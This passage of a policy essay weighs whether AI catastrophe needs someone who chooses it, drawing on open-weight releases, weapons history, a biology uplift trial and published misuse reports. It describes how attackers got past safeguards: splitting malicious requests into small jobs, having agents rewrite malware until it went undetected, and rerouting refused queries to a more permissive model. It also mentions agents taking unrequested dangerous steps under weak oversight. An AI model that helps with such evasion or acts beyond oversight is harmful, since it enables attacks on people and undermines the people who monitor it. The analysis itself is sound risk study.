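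The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have added slightly to biological capabilities, but it didn't substantially advance what was available. The researchers say these results contributed to the decision to publish.

This was a better test than asking an unmodified model to misbehave, because it imitated what a hostile user would do after downloading the weights. But the researchers used the methods of 2025, and anyone who kept a copy of the weights could apply better methods later. OpenAI also set the danger threshold itself. Even so, the test shows that a company can investigate the foreseeable effects of a release before deciding on it, so a company that skips such tests has chosen not to find out.

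In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair important software first. The decision cost Anthropic sales and gave its partners an advantage over everyone else, including small organisations with few security staff. Anthropic could still widen access later, which would have been pointless if it had published the weights.

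Companies disagreed openly about publication that summer. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories released a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". According to the summary in Ergocun's *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (2026), they argued that open-weight models let universities and start-ups build on advanced systems without training their own, and keep a few companies from capturing all the gains. They also argued that open weights let many researchers look for flaws, and that depending on a few closed models gives a society single points of failure. The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry distinct risks but thought prohibition was the wrong response. "Relying only on closed AI models is not inherently safer," they wrote, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Nvidia, Other US Tech Giants Champion Open Weight AI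 Models* (2026).

OpenAI and Google soon signed the letter. When it had 77 signatories, Anthropic was the only large supplier of language models that had not signed, according to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He proposed tighter export controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. The online essay *Cui Bono* reports this reply and says the letter had more than 270 signatories within two weeks.

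Despite the missing signature, both sides wanted open-weight models to remain legal and accepted that these models carry risks. They disagreed over whether a government should be able to delay a release until someone has tested the model. The signatories might well have called such a delay one of the "premature restrictions" they opposed.

Both sides also had money at stake, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. Lü Qian (2026), writing in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and that Meta's free models weaken competitors who charge subscriptions. *Cui Bono* makes a similar point about Anthropic, whose proposed limits on chips and distillation would protect its investment in closed models. These motives support one part of the diffusion claim, that ordinary business drives the spread. But the signatories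 told the US government that it faced a defining choice about open-weight models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody decides.

Governments can also influence the spread without banning anything. Dean W. Ball, who directs work on strategic futures at OpenAI, suggested on 17 July that federal agencies could issue vague guidance about Chinese open-weight models. According to LeMagIT, he thought the guidance would need little justification and would create enough legal risk to make regulated companies avoid the models. Such a policy might reduce the number of banks and hospitals that use them, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using a model he had already downloaded.

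### An accusation of copying

Some capabilities may spread because one company takes them from another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It said the accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, in violation of its terms.

In July, Huang Zhenxin, who heads the enterprise business for Moonshot's Kimi models, denied that the company's new Kimi K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. Lü reports that he attributed its improvement to original work on its architecture. Kimi K3 was released months after Anthropic's accusation, so his denial doesn't address the claim about the false accounts. Anthropic's evidence comes largely from its own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. An outside investigator with access to those records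 could do much to settle the matter.

If the accusation is true, it counts against the idea that nobody decides on the spread, because people would have had to open thousands of accounts under false pretences and keep replacing those that Anthropic closed. But their likely motive was to build a competitive product cheaply, so none of their decisions would have been malicious. The signatories of the July letter defended distillation as a legitimate way to improve models, so the dispute is partly about which kinds of copying count as ordinary business.

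### Why one release is enough

Even if every company decides carefully, the spread may depend on whichever is least cautious. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of well-meaning people, each of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If the action is in fact harmful, most may see this and hold back. But the person whose error most favours the action may go ahead, and only one person needs to act for everybody to be affected. In a larger group, the most favourable error is likely to be bigger.

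Suppose ten firms can each publish a dangerous capability, and each has an independent 10% chance of deciding to do so. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The chance would be 27% with three firms and 88% with twenty. To bring the risk for ten firms down to 10%, each firm would have to reduce its own chance to about 1%. A decision process that looks cautious to one company can therefore be far too loose for the industry. The access effect, by which falling costs let more groups reach a capability, raises the risk further by adding firms.

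Real firms don't judge independently, because they read the same research, hire from the same universities and sometimes use the same tests. If all ten reasoned identically from the same evidence, they would all publish or all hold back, and the chance of a release would be only 10%. Most cases lie in between. Suppose the evidence looks reassuring one time in five, and each firm has a 42% chance of publishing when it does and a 2% chance when it doesn't. Each firm's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one release is about 35%.

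Correlation lowers this number because it bunches the releases together. In all three versions, one firm in ten publishes on average. Independent judgements spread those releases over many occasions, while correlated judgements lead several firms to publish on the same occasion and none on most others. For weights that nobody can recall, the second and third releases add less harm than the first, so bunching reduces the total harm. But firms that share their tests also share the blind spots in them, and there may be no dissenting firm left to notice a mistake.

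Competition and shared judgement both make firms behave alike, but they work differently. A firm that fears losing customers to a rival's open model may publish something it would otherwise have held back. If such fears raised each firm's independent chance of publishing from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one would publish would rise to 89%.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which each member of a group should lean towards what the group would decide. A company about to be the first to publish a capability would ask why nine others with similar models had held back. But the others may have held back for reasons unrelated to safety. A company that sells access to a closed model has a financial reason to keep the weights private, so its restraint is weak evidence that publication would be dangerous. The principle would work better if companies shared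 their safety evaluations, because each could then see why the others had decided as they did.

### "Someone else would have released it"

A company that publishes a dangerous capability can argue that a rival would have done the same. In the example above, if one of ten firms holds back, the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%. The argument is true more often than not, but the firm's restraint would still prevent any release 39% of the time. The firm also can't be certain what its rivals plan, and each of them may be justifying its own release by arguing that this firm would publish anyway.

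OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models was a careful version of this argument. If gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, withholding it would have prevented little misuse. The argument is weaker when every company applies the same standard in turn. Suppose each new model is only 5% more capable, on some suitable scale, than the best one already published. No single release looks important, but after ten releases the best available model is 63% more capable than at the start. Comparing each release with the best model available on a fixed earlier date would show the total increase.

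Suppose that a rival is certain to follow in four months. Restraint still delays the new capability by four months, and the value of that delay depends on how people use it. Suppose also that attackers with the capability would cause one serious incident in the first month, and that defenders repair 15% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, so monthly incidents fall at the same rate. The total over time would be 1/0.15, or about 6.7 incidents. If defenders get a four-month start, about 52% of the vulnerable systems are left when the attacks begin, and the total falls to about 3.5.

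The calculation assumes that defenders start work before the release. If they learn of the danger only when the weights appear, the same 6.7 incidents happen four months later. Delaying a release quietly therefore does much less good than delaying it while telling defenders what to fix. This strengthens the case for Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, which gave the organisations with access both the warning and a tool for the repairs. But a warning helps only those who act on it, as the damage from the stolen NSA tool showed in 2017.

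A four-month delay would probably help less against a biological weapon. Repairing a program can take only days, but developing, testing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes much longer. The delay might still leave time to tighten the screening of DNA orders, if the rules and the staff were already in place.

The assumption that the rival would follow on the same date may also be wrong. Competitors can study a published model and train their own on its outputs, so restraint by the leader may delay them too. If so, the leader's decision achieves more than the reply implies. The reply is most convincing when an equally capable model is already available and nobody can withdraw it.

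### What sellers knew and what buyers intended

Two cases from the history of weapons show the need to distinguish the motives of people who spread a capability from those of people who use it.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a company that helped to develop centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. He took designs home to Pakistan, where he became a leading figure in its nuclear weapons programme, and later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003 officials intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya. A Malaysian engineering company had made the parts, and said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

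Khan knew what he was selling, and Libya later admitted that it had sought a weapon. If the Malaysian company's account is true, its staff contributed to the same programme without knowing it. Khan's reported motives include money, pride and a wish to help other Muslim countries. He could have had all of these motives without wanting anyone to explode a bomb. His sales were far from ordinary commerce, but they may not have been malicious in the strict sense of aiming at harm.

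In the early 1980s, Western companies sold Iraq chemicals and equipment that had civilian uses, such as making textiles or pesticides. Iraq made mustard gas and nerve agents with some of these supplies, and used the weapons against Iranian soldiers and later against its own Kurdish population. Sellers could less easily plead ignorance after United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. Several governments then restricted exports of the ingredients, and from 1985 they coordinated the controls through a forum called the Australia Group.

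Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, went on supplying Iraq with an ingredient of mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew of any intention to destroy the Kurds as a group. The court thus distinguished between van Anraat's desire for profit, his knowledge of how his goods were used, and what the Iraqi government intended to do with them.

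Like the early chemical suppliers, a company that publishes a model's weights sells or gives away something with many honest uses. Unlike van Anraat, it doesn't know its worst customer. A trader who ships drums of chemicals to a government at war can ask what that government is doing with them, and can stop after the first shipment. A company that publishes weights releases the same file to everyone at once. It may be nearly certain that some people will misuse the file without knowing who they will be. It has to weigh the foreseeable harm before the release, because it can't withhold the file afterward.

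## The case that catastrophe still needs a person who chooses it

Van Anraat's chemicals harmed people because the Iraqi government had decided to make mustard gas and use it. Supporters of the necessity claim think the same is true of AI. In their view, a dangerous capability may spread widely, with help from careless companies, but it kills nobody until a person deliberately uses it to kill.

They add that such people are rare. Hardly anyone wants to kill thousands of strangers, and those who do usually lack the scientific skill or the money, or can't prepare for months without a neighbour or police officer noticing.

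History gives this argument some support. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and in 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Several public figures and political scientists then predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. There was no attack on the scale they feared. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, which looks back on these forecasts, notes that Aum's leader hoped to start a war between Japan and the United States, but his attack killed about a dozen people. The review attributes the anthrax letters to a highly trained researcher at the leading American biodefence laboratory, who already had the skills and materials that most would-be attackers lack.

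Most of those quiet years came before anyone could ask a chatbot for laboratory advice. They are good evidence that few people had both the wish and the means, but weaker evidence that few people have the wish, because someone who thinks a plan is hopeless may never begin it.

### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away their passwords. The attacker searches social media for employees who have shared a lot about themselves, then sends each of them a personalised message. A model can help with every step, but only the attacker knows how the steps fit together. A request for a persuasive email looks the same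 whether the email is for marketing or theft. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse. They would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and checks on people who buy biological materials.

Some real cases fit this account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build software for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the operator split the work into small jobs. In another case, a Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, where they talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing game. The studio had fraudulently advertised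 its service as fully human, but Claude couldn't see the advertising.

The argument is weaker for the worst weapons. Full instructions for turning a known pathogen into a weapon have almost no honest uses, unlike a persuasive email, so a developer can refuse to supply them without knowing who is asking. But somebody would still have to follow the instructions before anyone was hurt, and the claim that catastrophe needs a person who chooses it requires no more than that.

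### Aum Shinrikyo's money and mistakes

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, had gone from predicting an apocalypse to trying to hasten one. Much of what outsiders know about its weapons programmes comes from Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), who interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

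The cult seemed well placed to make a biological weapon, but nobody appears to have fallen ill from what it made, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. In 1990 and 1993 the cult released its agents in and around Tokyo, including at the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Asahara eventually decided that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

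Bleek thinks several obstacles would each have been enough to stop the cult. It probably never had a dangerous organism. If it had obtained one, its members would probably have struggled to grow it, infected themselves, and failed to spread it effectively.

With so many obstacles, help with just one achieves little. If an attack takes four steps and a group has a 20% chance of managing each, its chance of completing all four is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. Doubling its chance at one step raises the total to only 0.32%, while doubling its chance at every step raises the total to 2.56%, sixteen times the original figure. A specialist recruited by the cult might have helped with only one step. A general-purpose AI model could help with most or all of them, if its advice is good and the group can carry it out.

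Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the 2011 study, doubted that advice would be enough in biology. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). But he thought people with suitable training could make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. Aum did make the nerve agent sarin, and its subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. That would probably count as a major attack by Casper's thresholds, though it fell far short of the apocalypse Asahara wanted.

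The need for secrecy also held the cult back. It didn't order organisms from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators could have traced them. After police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. A chatbot could have replaced some of the outside help the cult was afraid to seek. Conversations with a chatbot on a company's servers would have left a record there, but outsiders couldn't have seen any record of conversations with an open-weight model on the cult's own computers.

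In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Only about a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. Others seem to have worked in the weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were for. Bleek blames the failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of biological weapons, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Aum is therefore good evidence that intent and money aren't enough, but weak evidence that a more careful group would also have failed.

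### When a rare choice becomes almost certain

A few dangerous people matter more when the means of mass killing are easy to obtain. Bostrom illustrates this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with an imaginary history he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery, instead of the costly material a real bomb needs.

Bostrom doubts that a government could keep such a discovery secret. Scientists abroad would make it independently, and a ban on nuclear physics would lead students to guess at the reason. He expects that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities once the method was widely known.

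Bostrom assumes that any large population, including today's, contains an "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Most of them currently lack the means.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it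 is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. *Vulnerable world hypothesis* summarises Hanson (2018) as doubting that technology is making cases like easy nukes more likely, and as warning against relying too much on governance.

The more damage a weapon does in one attack, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive in a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb with a year's work. If the same five people could release a disease that kills billions, a single success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation, and he would expect one within a few years. Similarly, an AI system could cause a catastrophe by helping somebody start one severe pandemic, whereas it would have to help criminals shut down a great many hospitals to cause one that way.

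In the hospital example, the chance of an attack depended heavily on how many people could run the model. The same calculation works when people choose to attack much less often. Suppose that each person with access has a one-in-ten-million chance, *p*, of attempting an attack in a given year, that everyone decides independently, and that 1% of attempts succeed.

| People with access | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
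|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true values. Bleek's history allows a crude check on the first. Writing soon after the 2011 study, he knew of only two attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, which is roughly one a decade. If about a million people had the training and facilities to try, then about one in ten million of them tried each year. The million is a guess, though, and the rate might be higher if making such a weapon were easier, because the difficulty may have deterred some people.

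The people don't have to be alike, because when the individual chances are this small, only their average matters. The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack would give other people the idea, and an attack would also make the police more alert. If the same number of attempts came in clusters of five, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would drop from 9.5% to about 2% with a million people, but with a hundred million it would still be about 86%.

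The value of *p* would also change as access widened. A company's first million customers might be safer than average if the company vets them, while people who download a model with its safeguards removed might be more dangerous. Once everyone who wants to attack has the capability, further users add no risk.

Even if a catastrophe requires someone to choose it, someone among a hundred million users will almost certainly choose to attack, just as an insurer can expect some arson every year without knowing who will commit it. The rarity of murderous intent is therefore most reassuring while few people have access. Once access is wide, safety depends mainly on how often attempts fail. Even a 9.5% chance of a successful attack each year amounts to about a 63% chance of at least one over ten years.

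### How much AI helps a beginner

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They gave participants no written procedures and did not teach them the techniques.

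Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. This difference is well within the range of chance. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data after the experiment, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

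The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its designers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further within the tasks: a larger share of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. That could matter for an attacker who has more than eight weeks.

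As a rough guide to scale, if AI multiplied the success rate in the last row of the table above by 1.42, from 1% to 1.42% per attempt, the yearly chance of at least one success would rise from 9.5% to about 13%. At the two ends of the interval, it would be about 7% and 23%. But the trial measured separate laboratory tasks, and an attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and spread the result, none of which the participants did. The gains also did not multiply from step to step as they do in the four-step example. The estimated gain for the whole core sequence was 1.32, slightly below the figure for a typical single task.

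The reason the AI group did no better matters, because some obstacles will shrink as models improve and others may not. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work. But the models also often recommended the wrong pieces of DNA in the task that required choosing them, and a beginner had little chance of noticing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They conclude that lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier, since the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They also find that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

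SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so a beginner's inexperience is a weak safeguard. One result of the trial supports them. In the internet group, 55% managed to grow cells in a dish without AI or a teacher, although this was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. Most people in both groups failed the other tasks. Correct advice will probably help with the task that depended on choosing the right DNA, but it is harder to say how much it would help with the rest, because the reanalysis graded the advice without having new beginners try it in a laboratory.

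Anthropic has become less reassuring about its models since the trial. It says its tests clearly showed that two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell well short of giving a skilled person meaningful help with dangerous biological research. It can't say the same of its current models, and it released Claude Fable 5 with tighter restrictions on biological questions. A model meets a separate threshold, called CB-1, if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold. Anthropic added safeguards and rated the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

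These are a company's judgements about its own products, and the trial gives reason to treat them with caution. Before it began, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would raise the completion rate from 12% to 27%. They had seen how well the models did on written biology tests and overestimated how much that would help a beginner in the lab. The same error could affect assessments of the 2026 models. But those models are better than the ones in the trial, so the trial's result is a poor guide to what they can do.

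Several scientists expect AI to help trained people first. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI would amplify existing expertise rather than remove the need for it. Australian researchers quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* say that laboratory work still requires real skill, as well as equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. That price would deter most lone attackers, though Aum Shinrikyo could have paid it many times over.

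### The misuse that Anthropic has caught

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Claude did most of the technical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was working in a similar way. One Russian-speaking operator had AI agents test malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. In another case, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of copying login credentials from the systems of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how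 well they coordinate their AI tools rather than for their technical skill.

These cases are strong evidence that AI makes skilled hacking available to less skilled people. They also show that harmful intent is common when people can gain from it. The argument from scarce intent applies to mass killing, not to theft or espionage. Most of these hackers wanted money or secrets, and a victim still in business is worth more to them than a ruined one. None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, but somebody with different aims could use many of the same methods to shut down a hospital or a power company. The cases are therefore better evidence of the means for a large cyberattack than of anyone's wish to carry one out.

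One case from the same report resembles Aum more closely. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing guidance software for rockets, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Aum also kept trying after its failures, but it had no AI to consult. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. It banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

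The September report also described five cases of research that could support biological weapons. In one, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters had confined this work to its weakest models, which the company thinks gave mainly clerical help. In another, somebody used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application about the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In a third, a service that resold access to Claude sent questions to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude refused them.

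The people in these cases were working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. If the scientists meant no harm, none of them misused Claude in the strict sense, although they broke Anthropic's rules and some of them hid what they were doing. Their secrecy doesn't show whether they meant harm, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries and even a vaccine researcher would have had to disguise where the requests came from. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that users don't announce a plan to kill everybody as a comic-book villain would.

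Even the users may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Somebody at the top had chosen to build weapons, as the necessity claim requires. But if the programme's ordinary scientists had used an AI system, the company running it would have seen honest people asking reasonable questions. The necessity claim can therefore be true even when a search for malicious users would find almost none.

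There is less evidence from small-scale plots. Digi24 reports that police in India investigated a doctor and several others over an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, and that the suspects had consulted chatbots. It isn't clear whether the chatbots' answers helped them. Anthropic's records also cover only its own customers, so they don't include somebody who runs an open-weight model at home.

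In the cases Anthropic disclosed, people chose the targets or set the research goals. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* likewise finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. So far, the public record in biology is consistent with the claim that catastrophe needs a person who chooses it. But the same article warns that an agent with a broad research goal and weak oversight might take dangerous steps that its supervisors never asked for.

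## The case that catastrophe can happen without malice

An AI agent that takes dangerous steps on its own could do great damage without anyone wanting it to. So could a badly run laboratory, or rival armies that automate their weapons because each fears the other. If any of these could lead to catastrophe, then catastrophe doesn't require someone to choose it, even if deliberate attacks remain more likely.

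*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses three dangers that don't require malice: careless organisations, competition, and AI systems that pursue goals against human interests. Much of its evidence comes from disasters in other industries.

### Accidents in careless organisations

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the leak to a procedural failure and poor maintenance. It killed about five times as many people as Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, though nobody meant to release the spores or kill the people of Sverdlovsk. A supporter of the necessity claim could reply that somebody had chosen to develop anthrax as a weapon, but a civilian laboratory with equally poor maintenance could also leak a pathogen.

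The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems because nobody can fully foresee how the parts will interact. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators a valve was closed. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people run aircraft carriers and air traffic control for years without a catastrophe, so good management evidently helps. They think AI developers are worse placed than nuclear engineers, who at least understand the physics of a reactor.

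While tidying their code, researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of the reward for a language model they were training to write uplifting text. Training then favoured the worst outputs, and overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. In 2022 other researchers deliberately made a similar change to a drug-design system, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. If someone had made that change by accident, the result would have been a list of poisons, which could not harm anyone until someone made them.

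Many AI accidents likewise lead to catastrophe only if someone exploits the mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story in which a company's executives repeatedly overrule their chief risk officer, and terrorists eventually use the company's model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The executives' carelessness helps cause the disaster, but the terrorists are still necessary, so the story is consistent with the claim that catastrophe needs someone who chooses it. An accident would refute that claim only if it could cause a catastrophe without such a person, for example because the faulty system already controlled a laboratory or a power grid.

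### Rivals who would all rather slow down

Competition can make managers take risks they would otherwise avoid. In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and injuring up to half a million. Investigators found that the owner, a subsidiary of Union Carbide, had neglected maintenance and staff training as profits fell.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a similar pressure could start a war. Officers find that AI systems give better advice than their staff, so they rely more on the systems. A new weapon then shortens the time in which a country can respond to an attack. Each government lets its systems retaliate automatically, because a human decision would come too late. All the governments would prefer less automation, but none trusts the others to hold back. Eventually one system wrongly detects an attack and strikes, the other side's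 system strikes back, and the war ends before anyone finds the error.

Each of these decisions can make sense to the person who makes it. In one of the paper's examples, a commander accepts a 10% chance of losing control of AI weapons because the alternative seems to be a 99% chance of losing a war.

In September 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong and didn't pass the warning on. But leaving the decision to a person doesn't guarantee restraint. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

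Suppose that two countries have automated their retaliation, and that each system has a 0.5% chance a year of launching on a false alarm. The chance of at least one launch over 30 years is:

1 − 0.995^60 ≈ 26%

If officers caught nine false alarms out of ten, the chance would fall to about 3%. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that a small yearly risk of error can build up just as a small yearly risk of attack can.

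The commanders did choose to kill, since that is what the weapons are for, but only in response to an attack, and there was no attack. Automated war is probably the clearest counterexample to the necessity claim, because it requires no great advance in AI and no hostile plan. It does require governments to give machines control of very destructive weapons, which they can still refuse to do.

### A slow loss of influence

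Competition might also lead to catastrophe without a war or any sudden event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures through many ordinary decisions.

The argument starts from the claim that these institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of national income. Companies have to please customers, and governments have to keep taxpayers reasonably content. Even the cruellest governments in history needed people to work for them, which set some limit on how badly they could treat people.

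AI could remove companies' and governments' dependence on people in stages. Companies that let AI systems do the work and make the decisions would outcompete those that insisted on human staff. As people came to expect this, they would spend less on training, which would make human workers even less competitive. Wages would shrink as a share of income, so ordinary consumers would have less influence over what companies produced. Governments that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to citizens. The companies that gained from the change could spend some of their profits persuading politicians and the public not to stop it.

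Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. For example, if the economy grew tenfold while workers' share of income fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would stay the same, but workers would have much less economic influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy.

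Only the second outcome would clearly count as a catastrophe by Bostrom's measure, which requires mass death or a collapse in economic output. In the first, output would rise. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe in either case. Anyone who thinks their argument refutes the claim that catastrophe needs someone to choose it therefore has to accept a broad definition of catastrophe or expect the second, worse outcome.

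If humanity gradually lost control, though, it would be hard to find a culprit. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a loss as unintentional and caused by many agents. The executives who replaced staff and lobbied against taxes would be pursuing profit, and none of them would need to want humanity to lose its influence.

The prediction rests on a long chain of steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for important work, workers would keep much of their bargaining power. Voters could also see the change coming and tax or restrict AI while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same economic pressures would also be weakening politics. Nobody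 can check this against history, because no society has ever managed without human labour.

### Goals that nobody gave

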